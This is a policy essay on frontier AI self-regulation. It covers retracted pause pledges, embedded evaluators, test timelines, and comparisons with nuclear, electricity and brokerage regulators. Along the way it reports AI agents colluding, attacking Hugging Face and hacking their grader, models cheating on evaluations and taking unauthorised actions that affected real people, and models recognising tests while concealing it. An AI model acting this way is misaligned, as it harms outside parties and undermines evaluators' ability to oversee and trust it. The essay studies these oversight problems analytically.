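The grades depend on who gives them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the Future of Life Institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risks and that several reviewers share its concerns. Four of the nine companies did not answer the institute's survey, which may have lowered their grades. Mistral, one of the four, complained that the method penalises developers who publish their models' weights and let customers add their own controls. These objections cast more doubt on the precise rankings than on the finding that companies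 have withdrawn promises, which anyone can check against the old documents. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached danger thresholds.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In it, the company promised to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind the models' abilities, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic removed this commitment 29 months later, in version 3.0, published in February 2026.

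The company argued that a careful developer that paused alone would leave the least careful ones to set the pace and would lose the frontier models it needs for safety research. In November 2026, Amodei added in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

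The index's reviewers called the four companies' retreat a "moving goalpost" and said it had undermined safety frameworks throughout the industry. One of them, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, accused companies of planning to release systems even when doing so is demonstrably unsafe. The institute advised Anthropic to restore the commitment.

Anthropic's reasoning is plausible, but it was just as plausible in 2023, when its rivals were equally free to carry on. The main difference by 2026 was that models had become much more capable, so the promise was more likely to require an expensive pause. A pledge gives the public little protection if the company withdraws it when it might start to matter. But the old promise was probably never a good prediction of what Anthropic would do under heavy competition, and Anthropic may be more honest about that in the new text. A private regulator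 therefore needs rules that its members cannot rewrite on their own.

### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running internally attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how the agents communicated and cooperated with each other beforehand. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them.

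On 18 August, three to seven weeks after the attack, depending on which day in July it happened, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a method that trains models by rewarding them for success. OpenAI also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company's frontier training now runs without live internet access.

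No group of companies changed anyone's engineering that fast. OpenAI could move faster because it didn't need a rival's consent and it controlled the computers. It was one of the four companies that had weakened their pledges to pause, so a company's pledge was a poor guide to whether it would pause.

Counting only the weeks since July may understate how long the response took, though. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If those warnings were the first credible sign of the risk, OpenAI took months to respond, and outsiders who had seen the same warnings might have acted sooner. The breach of Australia's Medicare portal in June also came before the attack on Hugging Face.

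### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei proposed in September that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The team would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Anthropic committed to this on its own. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had started work. It was also using SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators.

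EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave six METR staff equipment and a workspace. Evaluators with this kind of access can notice risks sooner because they can see problems during training instead of waiting for a finished model. They can also check compliance day to day, while an annual audit might miss a violation that the company has since fixed.

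METR published its first report from inside Anthropic on 5 November, three weeks after the announcement. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR explains that it could share its broadest conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help competitors advance. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material, so readers know roughly what is missing but have to trust METR's judgement.

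In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, an essay published before the work began, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, is too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its employees have strong social ties to staff at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those staff. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR.

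The most serious objection is that embedded evaluators lack authority. Amodei compares them to the officials whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot remove those officials. METR can find a problem quickly and, within limits, tell the public that it exists, but it cannot make Anthropic fix it.

### Would a shared body have made rivals follow?

When OpenAI paused, its rivals were free to keep training. An example with invented numbers shows why they might. Suppose a company that pauses for two weeks to repair test environments loses 10 points if its rivals keep training, but only 2 if they pause too, because then no company gets ahead. The lower risk of an accident after the repairs is worth 6 points to the company.

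A company that pauses alone loses 4 points, while one that pauses with all the others gains 4. OpenAI had just had a public disaster, so the repairs might have been worth 15 points to it, and it would have paused whatever the others did. Companies without a recent disaster would wait for one another. A shared body could help by asking them all to pause on the same day.

That might not be enough to prevent cheating. If a company that secretly keeps training while the others pause gains 8 points in new business, it does better than the 4 points it would get by cooperating. To deter this, the body would have to detect the cheating and impose a penalty worth more than 4 points. Embedded evaluators might detect it, but a voluntary forum could only expel the company, and expulsion may be too small a penalty.

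Competition law is another obstacle, and chatbot subscribers have already sued four developers over an alleged agreement to slow down. Amodei says some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and will need government support. A shared body could more easily have spread the technical lesson, by telling every member how OpenAI's models got out and asking each to test its own systems within a week. The Forum's information-sharing agreement already allows such warnings, but it does not require anyone to run the test.

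Rivals sometimes copy each other without being told to. Amodei says when recruits tell other employers they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those employers almost always become more interested in it. He calls this a "race to the top". The September accord gives his theory some support, because five other companies agreed to outside auditors or evaluators in the same month that he proposed embedding them. But their promise was weaker, since an auditor need not have an employee's access, and they made it after the White House asked them to. Amodei himself called on governments to make other frontier companies accept embedded evaluators.

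### A formal standard

The industry can also agree on rules through standards committees, which are slower. In June 2026 one US committee, the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS), sought participants for a project to write a framework for managing risks particular to frontier AI. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited people from industry, government, universities and civil society, a wider group than the companies planning SAFA. Chris Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum's executive director, backs the project and expects it to help risk management keep pace with the technology.

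The announcement gave no completion date. Standards of this kind usually take 18 to 36 months, because participants have to draft a text, answer objections and reach a consensus. Counting from the June announcement, the standard would be finished between December 2027 and June 2029. A company that launches a model every four months would release four to nine models in that time. California took less than 18 months to bring SB 53 into force.

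Speed matters less if the standard describes a process, such as how to identify a risk, set a threshold and record who approved a launch, because those instructions could remain useful for years. But a specific test for hacking ability could become too easy before the committee finished voting on it, so someone else would have to write and update the tests.

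## Can experts test a frontier model in the time available?

Experts can screen a new model for dangerous abilities in a week or two. If the model looks dangerous, a thorough examination can take longer than 30 days, the most that either Hassabis's plan or the June executive order allows. Some of the delay is procedural, such as waiting for access, and a private body might reduce it. The rest arises because researchers have not agreed how to measure several of the dangers or what result should stop a launch. Taylor (2026) argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that AI capabilities are growing rapidly while the capacity to check them is not. Taylor set up CAISI, the US government's testing centre, and now runs an AI company.

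### From access to a decision

Outside evaluators can start testing only after the developer gives them a secure connection to the model. They often get a version with its safeguards weakened or removed, because a model that refuses to discuss hacking may still be good at it, and an attacker who got past the refusals would benefit from that ability. Adding evaluators doesn't shorten this step, since the developer decides when to open the connection.

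Evaluators also need a description of the danger they are testing for. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes mapping the routes from an ability, such as writing attack code, to a harm, such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Evaluators can do this before the model arrives, but they often need secret information about likely attackers, which a private body may not have.

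Next, the evaluators need test tasks. Some are questions that software marks automatically. Others require the model to find a hidden piece of text, or "flag", inside a target computer system. Experts also try by hand to get dangerous help out of the model. The evaluators need many tasks because a model that scores poorly in one kind of hacking may still be skilled in another. More staff would help a great deal with this work, and they too can work in advance. AISI spent two years building its testing software and in June 2026 published a guide that other organisations can use to build their own, so a new private body would not have to start from nothing.

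Running the tasks takes computing power, so this step needs money more than staff. AISI found that raising the usual limits on how much computing an AI agent may use changed both its measured ability and the difficulty of the tasks it could solve. A tester on a small budget may therefore conclude that a model cannot do something a well-funded attacker could make it do.

A model's test score means little without a human baseline, which shows how an expert or a beginner performs on the same task. The most demanding baseline studies compare people who have the model with people who have only ordinary tools such as internet search. More staff could run several sessions at once, but if a task takes an expert a week, measuring the baseline takes at least a week.

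Then someone has to interpret the results. The model may have failed because the evaluators gave it poor instructions, or succeeded because it cheated. AISI found cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability, including one case where a model tried to get into the evaluation system. AISI uses software to look for cheating but warns that the software may miss some. More trained reviewers would shorten this step.

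Finally, a threshold determines which results should delay a launch. More staff would not help much in setting one, because the choice depends on how much risk is acceptable. In 2024 AISI had only begun to identify thresholds, and it thought the science was too immature to certify any model as safe. Fatima Faisal Khan, of the think tank Institute for Security + Technology, found a similar gap in OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for federal rules, which would require companies to evaluate the risk of losing control of a model even though there is no accepted way to measure it.

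AISI's 2024 plan divided tests into three tiers to cope with short deadlines. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. If the results are worrying, evaluators do one to two weeks of manual work. A large jump in ability leads to extensive expert testing and perhaps a human study, which can take several weeks. If "several" means at least three, a model that goes through all three tiers needs five weeks or more. A 30-day window is therefore too short for the models that cause the most concern, although it is long enough for those that need only automated tests. AISI described the tiers as a work in progress, and its tools have improved since.

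### What public testers do now

CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models not yet released, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. Similar 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continue on updated terms, Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

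CAISI averaged just over two evaluations a month if its count starts with its November 2024 joint test with AISI of an Anthropic model. But the total counts a quick automated run and a study lasting several weeks as one evaluation each, so it is a poor measure of how thorough the tests were.

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). At Thomas's estimate of $1 million per engineer, that would pay for ten engineers and leave nothing for computers. CAISI, whose new name includes "Super Intelligence", has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said that the government had recently asked it to report informally to a White House office.

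AISI is better equipped. It had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024 and had studied more than 30 frontier systems by the end of 2025. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release and recruiting top technical talent into government despite paying less than the private sector. Its recruitment record weakens the argument that only a private body can hire AI experts.

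However, AISI cannot compel a company to share a model. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly not going to let it test their new models, according to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reported that the Trump administration had asked US developers not to give AISI unreleased models but had dropped that request by 11 October. Having more evaluators would not have restored access sooner. Neither AISI nor CAISI appears to publish how many days of access it usually gets.

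Accidents can also interrupt testing. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AI agents took unauthorised actions in ten of the 122 test attempts AISI ran on seven models from 25 to 28 July. Some of these actions affected real people outside the test. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests while it restricted internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most evaluation could resume. If every launch needed one private body's approval, a similar pause would force that body to delay launches or approve models without its most important tests.

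The governments already have much of the expertise a private body would need, but it is unevenly spread. Khan notes that the US government has classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computers, but lacks guaranteed access to models, the newest testing methods and the developers' own staff. A private body would probably have the opposite strengths. Khan argues that because there are only about five frontier labs to examine, a government team could be faster and more independent than a private system built from scratch. AISI's record supports this, but CAISI would need a much larger budget.

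Public experts can also be slow to agree on methods. A network of government testers from nine countries and the European Union was founded in 2024 and finished its first best-practice guidance in July 2026, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

### Tests that become too easy

AISI measures hacking ability partly with two cyber ranges, simulated company networks that a model has to attack in many steps. In May 2026, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete both. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that it succeeded in six of ten attempts at one range and three of ten at the other. A success rate of three in ten leaves room to measure improvement, but once a model succeeds every time, the range can provide only a lower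 bound on its ability.

AISI also tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete on their own. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. The best models then exceeded that trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, though it was unclear whether this was a lasting change or a single jump. If a test used tasks four times as long as today's models can complete, models would catch up after two doublings, which would take sixteen months at the old rate and just over nine at the new one.

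More staff could write harder tests, but human baselines for those tests would take longer to collect. Taylor wants public, standardised tools, which outsiders could use to check results. Hassabis prefers secret tests, which developers would find harder to train for. One compromise would be to publish the method and old tasks while keeping current tasks private.

### Models that suspect a test

A test of how a model behaves is useful only if the model behaves the same way outside the test. A model that recognises a test might follow the rules more carefully than usual or deliberately score badly on a dangerous skill. It has become hard to prevent models from recognising tests. In AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese-language account of AISI's December findings.

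A model can consider whether it is being tested without concluding that it is, or acting differently because of it. But evaluators have few runs in which the thought did not come up to compare with the rest. A good result is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be, though a bad result is still a warning.

A model's written reasoning may not show that it has recognized a test. In AISI's earlier tests of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, the model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, according to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*. Its predecessor identified them 72% of the time and disclosed this in 11% of interactions.

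More realistic tests would help, but building them is difficult and takes skilled staff. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent inside one of its isolated test environments had worked out AISI's name, despite precautions. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models, argues that outside testers now need "white-box" access, which lets them examine and alter a model's internal workings. Testers could then try to suppress the signs that the model has recognised a test and see whether its behaviour changes. This would require developers to share more of their secrets, and the method is still new.

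Evaluators could rely more on monitoring models after release, typically by having one AI system check another's actions and written reasoning. But AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

### Dangers that arise before the review

Tests before release come too late for incidents like July's attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out while running internally. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (12 October 2026) concludes that progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk, especially because risks now emerge earlier, during development.

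Anthropic added a 24-hour review before it put Claude Mythos Preview into wider internal use as an agent. According to the Institute for Security + Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored internal use. Some problems develop over long tasks, which are hard to reproduce in a short review. Evaluators embedded in a company, like METR's at Anthropic, have a better chance of seeing these problems.

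OpenAI now thinks companies should have to document safety before they continue a frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes a full safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, as an aspiration. If outsiders reviewed these documents, they would need to do so repeatedly during training rather than in a single 30-day window.

AISI has chosen to keep its best-practice advice to developers voluntary. This lets it revise the advice quickly and suits a body that depends on companies' goodwill for access, but developers can ignore the advice.

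### A 30-day window

Suppose a company gives a tester 30 days before launch. Getting access takes 5 days, testing 15 and analysis 7. That leaves 3 days to fix any problem and test the model again.

If the company needs 4 days to repair its safeguards and the tester needs 6 to check them, the work finishes on day 37. The table shows what would happen if the tester hired more analysts to cut analysis to 4 days, or if the two sides arranged access in advance to cut that step to 1 day. The durations are hypothetical.

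| Arrangement | Access | Testing | Analysis | Days left | Retest finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 5 | 15 | 7 | 3 | Day 37 |
| More analysts | 5 | 15 | 4 | 6 | Day 34 |
| Access arranged in advance | 1 | 15 | 7 | 7 | Day 33 |
| Both | 1 | 15 | 4 | 10 | Day 30 |

The tester can only just meet the deadline by both arranging access early and hiring analysts. Arranging access early saves more time, and a private body could require it in its membership terms, or an agency in a contract. Neither change shortens the testing itself. Dropping the expert work would cut testing from 15 days to 8, but the tester would then know less about the model.

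The example also assumes that the company submits the final model on day one. If the company keeps training the model during the review, some results will apply to a version it won't sell. If it submits the model only 3 days before launch, as Hassabis's plan would allow, the tester will still be waiting for access when the model goes on sale.

### Release or delay?

Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would have to evaluate frontier models before release, but it could not block them, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Khan points out that such a requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up. On $10 million a year, CAISI might miss deadlines often. A company would also have little reason to hand over its model quickly, since any delay would reduce CAISI's time for testing.

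Anthropic's plan, published eight days later, would let the government reverse a release as well as block one. If a review ran past launch, the government could still act on what the tester found.

Making delay the default gives companies a reason to cooperate early, but it lets a slow or underfunded tester keep safe products off the market. Rivals could gain from the delay, which is a particular concern if they sit on the private body's board.

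Whether to delay a release for more testing depends on what the tests have already found. Suppose a week's delay costs a company and its customers $50 million, and the unfinished tests have a 1 in 100 chance of revealing a flaw that would otherwise cause $20 billion of harm. Waiting avoids an expected $200 million of harm, so it is worth the $50 million. If the early tests found nothing unusual and the chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected benefit falls to $20 million and the company should release the model. These numbers are invented, and no tester can estimate such probabilities precisely, but a rule could follow the same reasoning. It could allow release on day 30 if the automated tests raised no concern, and require a short extension if they did. Time lost because the company was late in providing access would not count.

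A developer can sometimes release the model to a small group of customers under close monitoring while the tester finishes, and withdraw it if something goes wrong. This does not work for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall the copies. An unfinished review is therefore a stronger reason to delay such a model.

The White House finalised a testing framework in August that may already contain a rule for late reviews, but the framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A private body could at least publish its own rule before the first review begins, though a voluntary body such as SAFA could not enforce it.

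## What do private regulators in other industries show?

Private bodies have helped to regulate nuclear power, electricity and stockbroking in the United States for decades, but their speed has varied widely. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has warned plants about faults while the public regulator was still drafting its own notice. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) put its first cold-weather rule into force twelve years after a freeze shut down power plants across Texas. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) has put minor rule changes into effect on the day it filed them, but spent almost six years on one that divided brokers and investors. All three bodies have also missed serious dangers.

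### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the industry to set and enforce its own standards in addition to obeying stricter public ones, and in December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Before the accident, according to *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), each utility behaved like an "island unto itself". Afterward, utilities feared that the worst operator among them could lose them all the public's trust.

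The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has no legal authority over its members, according to *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a study by Congress's audit office, the GAO. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, has the power to license, fine and close plants. INPO's board consists mainly of utility chief executives. INPO has 22 members, about 375 staff and a budget of about $110 million, according to its own chapter in the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026).

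The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill studied INPO in 2011 as a possible model for offshore drilling. It found that INPO inspected every nuclear site every two years with a team of about 20. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one visit. The team spent two weeks reviewing data from the plant, two weeks on site, and one or two weeks on the report. INPO matched industry salaries, so it avoided the shortage of experts that troubles government inspectors. Each inspection still took five or six weeks for a plant of a familiar design, which is longer than the 30 days that Hassabis would allow for a new AI model.

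The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) grades each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, its president gathered the chief executives in a private room and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 meant a shutdown, though INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. At the dinner afterwards, INPO named only the plants with a 1. The chief executives pressured poor performers but also lent them staff.

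Utilities also have a financial reason to stay in INPO and earn good grades. They insure their plants through a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which charges less for sites with good INPO grades. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and in practice would risk losing its cover. Federal rules require reactor owners to carry property insurance, so INPO membership, though formally voluntary, is close to mandatory in practice. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists insurance rates among the reasons the system works, along with the involvement of chief executives and an exclusive focus on safety.

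### How fast is INPO?

GAO's study describes two cases in which INPO acted faster than the NRC, the public regulator. In June 1989 the Brunswick plant in North Carolina had an electrical fault, and a botched attempt to fix it forced the operators to shut down a reactor. INPO sent the industry a report on 27 September. NRC staff decided in December that plants needed a warning, then dropped their draft when they learned that INPO had already issued one. In February 1990 INPO reported on badly adjusted relief valves while the NRC was still preparing its own notice.

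GAO counted about 12 such cases in two years, during which the NRC issued about 180 notices. The count leaves out events that both bodies published on, so we can't tell from it how often INPO was first. But the cases show that a private body can spread a technical warning quickly when its members are willing to report their own mistakes.

Getting a reluctant company to change took much longer. Starting in December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where some employees slept on the job. INPO sent more inspectors and sterner letters. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. An industry panel convened by INPO then condemned the company's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. The oil spill commission saw this as the moment when INPO proved its power. But stopping the reactors had taken more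 than two years and an order from the public regulator.

Since 2014, INPO has continuously monitored plants' performance data between visits, which lets it intervene earlier when it sees signs of decline. If a member will not cooperate, INPO can go to the company's board and, as a last step, suspend its membership. If a utility has broken federal rules and not reported it, INPO makes sure the NRC finds out.

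### The hole at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the top of the reactor vessel. The Government Accountability Office called this the most serious safety issue at a US nuclear plant since Three Mile Island. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had let the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, delay shutting the plant down for an inspection. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's private regulator, visited every plant regularly but also failed to prevent the damage.

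In a confidential report later leaked to the press, INPO blamed the company for putting production ahead of safety and warned that the problem might be wider (Schaefer, 2002, *Lessons Learned From Davis-Besse*). An internal task force concluded that the regulator, the owner and the industry had all failed to follow up adequately on relevant experience at other plants (cited in NRC, 2004). Sharing such experience is one of INPO's main jobs. Two sets of inspectors missed the fault, although it had developed over years in a type of reactor that engineers knew well.

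US nuclear plants have nonetheless become safer by most measures. They have far fewer emergency shutdowns than in the 1980s, and by 2011 workers' collective radiation exposure had fallen to about a sixth of its 1980s level. INPO probably deserves some of the credit. But the NRC also tightened its rules after 1979, and no group of American plants stayed outside INPO for comparison.

Nuclear utilities also save money by operating safely. An INPO executive told Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. An AI company that delays a launch to fix a safeguard, by contrast, usually earns less.

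INPO's success has also tempted the public regulator to inspect less. In 1982 the NRC cut one type of special team inspection from ten a year to between three and six because INPO was doing similar work. In 2026 the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, justified plans for fewer inspections partly by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. INPO depends on the NRC's power to close a plant, as Peach Bottom showed, so a weaker NRC would also weaken INPO.

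The public sees little of this because INPO keeps its evaluations secret, believing that plant staff would otherwise be less candid. Each time the NRC dropped a notice because INPO had already warned the industry, the public had one less document to read. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices regardless. Two years later, a watchdog group compared some secret INPO reports with public NRC ones and found operational problems that the NRC had apparently neither investigated nor disclosed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants*.

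### Electricity rules become compulsory

Utilities founded NERC in 1968, after a blackout across the north-eastern United States and Ontario in November 1965. It wrote voluntary rules for running the grid. In 1997, two expert panels, one convened by NERC and the other by the Energy Department, concluded that voluntary rules would not be enough once electricity companies were competing. NERC asked Congress for a law making its rules mandatory, but Congress did not pass one for years.

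On 14 August 2003 about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. The failure began in Ohio with FirstEnergy, which also owned Davis-Besse. The company had let trees grow too close to its power lines, and a software fault had disabled the alarms in its control room. Investigators found that the company had broken several of NERC's rules, but NERC had no power to fine it.

Congress passed a law in August 2005 to make reliability rules compulsory. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the public agency that regulates interstate electricity, chose NERC as the official rule-writer in July 2006, and the first 83 standards became binding in June 2007. Violators could now be fined up to $1 million a day.

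The statute came 24 months after the blackout, and binding rules took another 22 months, even though NERC already had staff, members and a rulebook. Counting from the experts' 1997 recommendations, the process took about a decade. SAFA, the body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, could be in the same position as NERC if it wrote good standards and a member or an outsider ignored them.

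### Twelve years to a cold-weather rule

NERC gained the legal power in 2007, but its process was still slow. A team drawn largely from the industry drafts each standard and invites comments. Power companies and other interested parties then vote, and a draft normally needs two-thirds of the weighted vote to pass. NERC's board adopts the standard and sends it to FERC for approval.

In February 2011 freezing weather knocked out power plants in Texas and nearby states, and grid operators had to cut power to millions of customers in rotation. That August, staff from FERC and NERC recommended better preparation for winter. NERC responded with a voluntary guideline. After another cold spell in January 2018 came close to causing blackouts, the staff recommended a mandatory standard.

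NERC was still working on that standard when a much worse storm hit Texas in February 2021. More than 200 people died, many of them from the cold. FERC approved NERC's first cold-weather requirements that August. According to JD Supra, they required power plants to have preparedness plans and train their staff. The requirements took effect in April 2023, twelve years and two months after the 2011 failures.

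A stricter standard, requiring equipment to withstand the cold, went through three versions. FERC approved the first on 16 February 2023, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FERC Approves New Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standards* (2023). But FERC found undefined terms, broad exemptions and long compliance periods, as DAA reported, and it ordered improvements. NERC filed the second version on 16 February 2024 (FERC, 2024). The first version was still not in force that June, the American Public Power Association noted, and the second replaced it before it took effect.

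The second version took effect in October 2024, almost 44 months after the storm. FERC had approved it in June but ordered changes in five areas within nine months, according to NERC. FERC wanted faster repairs and tighter limits on when a plant's owner could claim that a repair was impractical. The industry then voted down two drafts of the third version, Utility Dive reported. FERC (2025) approved the third version on 18 September 2025 and changed its start date so that it took effect thirteen days later. A companion standard on planning for cold weather also took effect only in October 2025, as NERC had announced in its *Statement on February FERC Open Meeting*.

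More of the delay came from NERC than from FERC, its supervisor. NERC took twelve months to revise the first version, and FERC took a little over four to review the result. Engineers have long known how to insulate and heat a pipe, so lack of knowledge was not the cause. The companies that would have to pay for the work also had votes on the standard, which may explain both the exemptions that FERC objected to and the failed ballots. FERC could send a weak standard back but could not write a better one itself. For AI, Thomas wants the supervisor to be able to impose its own rule.

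In this case, a legislature and a public agency acted faster than NERC. The governor of Texas signed a law on winter preparation in June 2021, and the state's utility commission adopted a first rule in October. Power plants had to comply by 1 December, nine and a half months after the storm. Texas had to regulate only its own plants, and its lawmakers had done little after the 2011 failures except require reports. But they acted quickly once voters had suffered through a disaster, whereas NERC's process took years even after the storm.

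None of NERC's new cold-weather requirements was yet in force when another storm, Elliott, arrived in December 2022. Power plants failed again, and utilities in the south-east cut power to some customers.

### From filing to approval at FINRA

Congress authorised private associations of stockbrokers in 1938, nine years after the Wall Street crash, and FINRA's predecessor registered with the SEC in 1939. Because the statute came first, the association could discipline its members from the start, although brokers could stay out until Congress made membership compulsory in 1983. According to the Cato Institute, the SEC's role grew over time. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, wanted the government to hold its power in reserve and hoped never to use it, but in 1975 Congress required the SEC to approve many more of the private bodies' rules and gave it more power to change them.

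FINRA staff usually draft a rule and send it to advisory committees and the board. FINRA often publishes the idea for comment before filing a formal proposal with the SEC, which then invites comments again. Once the proposal appears in the Federal Register, the SEC has 45 days, which it can extend to 90, to approve it, reject it or open a longer review. A longer review can run until 180 days after publication, or 240 with an extension. If the SEC misses its final deadline, the rule is automatically approved.

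Some rule changes take effect as soon as FINRA files them, including fee changes, administrative changes and interpretations of existing rules. Changes that do not significantly affect investors or competition also need no prior approval, but they normally cannot take effect until 30 days after filing. The SEC can suspend any of these changes within 60 days of filing and then decide whether to approve it.

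On 8 May 2020, eight weeks after the United States declared a national emergency over COVID-19, FINRA filed temporary changes to deadlines and to how parties could deliver legal papers. Few people had reason to object to the changes, and the SEC let them take effect without the usual wait.

Reform of expungement was much slower. Brokers can ask arbitrators to erase customers' complaints from the public record, and arbitrators had been granting most requests. In December 2017 FINRA asked for comments on a plan to send these requests to specially trained arbitrators. It filed a proposal in September 2020, withdrew it in May 2021 after criticism from state regulators and investors' advocates, and filed a stronger one in July 2022. The SEC approved that version in April 2023, at the end of the 240 days it had to decide, and it took effect in October 2023.

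The reform took 70 months. FINRA was consulting or drafting for about 48 months, the SEC had a proposal before it for about 16, and brokers and arbitrators had six months to prepare. As with the cold-weather standard, the private body accounted for most of the delay. The SEC's deadlines limited only the last part of the process.

An AI regulator with the same procedure could correct an error in a reporting form at once. A harder hacking test would probably not qualify for the fast route, because it could affect competition by keeping a company's model off the market. If the supervisor took all 240 days to approve the test, a company that launches a model every four months would release two in that time.

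### Five warnings about Stanford

FINRA can fine firms and expel them from the industry, but it has to notice the misconduct first. In 2009 a committee of its public governors examined why it had missed two enormous Ponzi schemes, run by Allen Stanford and Bernard Madoff, which paid earlier investors with later investors' money.

FINRA's predecessor received credible warnings about Stanford from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005, according to FINRA (2009). One was a five-page letter from the SEC's Fort Worth office, which explained why the returns on Stanford's certificates of deposit were "too good to be true". Staff in Dallas cut their investigation short because they were unsure whether certificates issued by an offshore bank counted as securities and therefore fell under their authority. The firm received a $10,000 fine for its advertising.

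FINRA did not open a fraud investigation until January 2008, 30 months after the letter. Customers held about $1.5 billion of the certificates in October 2004 and about $7.2 billion when the SEC shut the scheme down in February 2009. The Dallas office did not send the letter to senior managers in Washington until December 2008, and FINRA had no central database where one examiner could have seen all five warnings.

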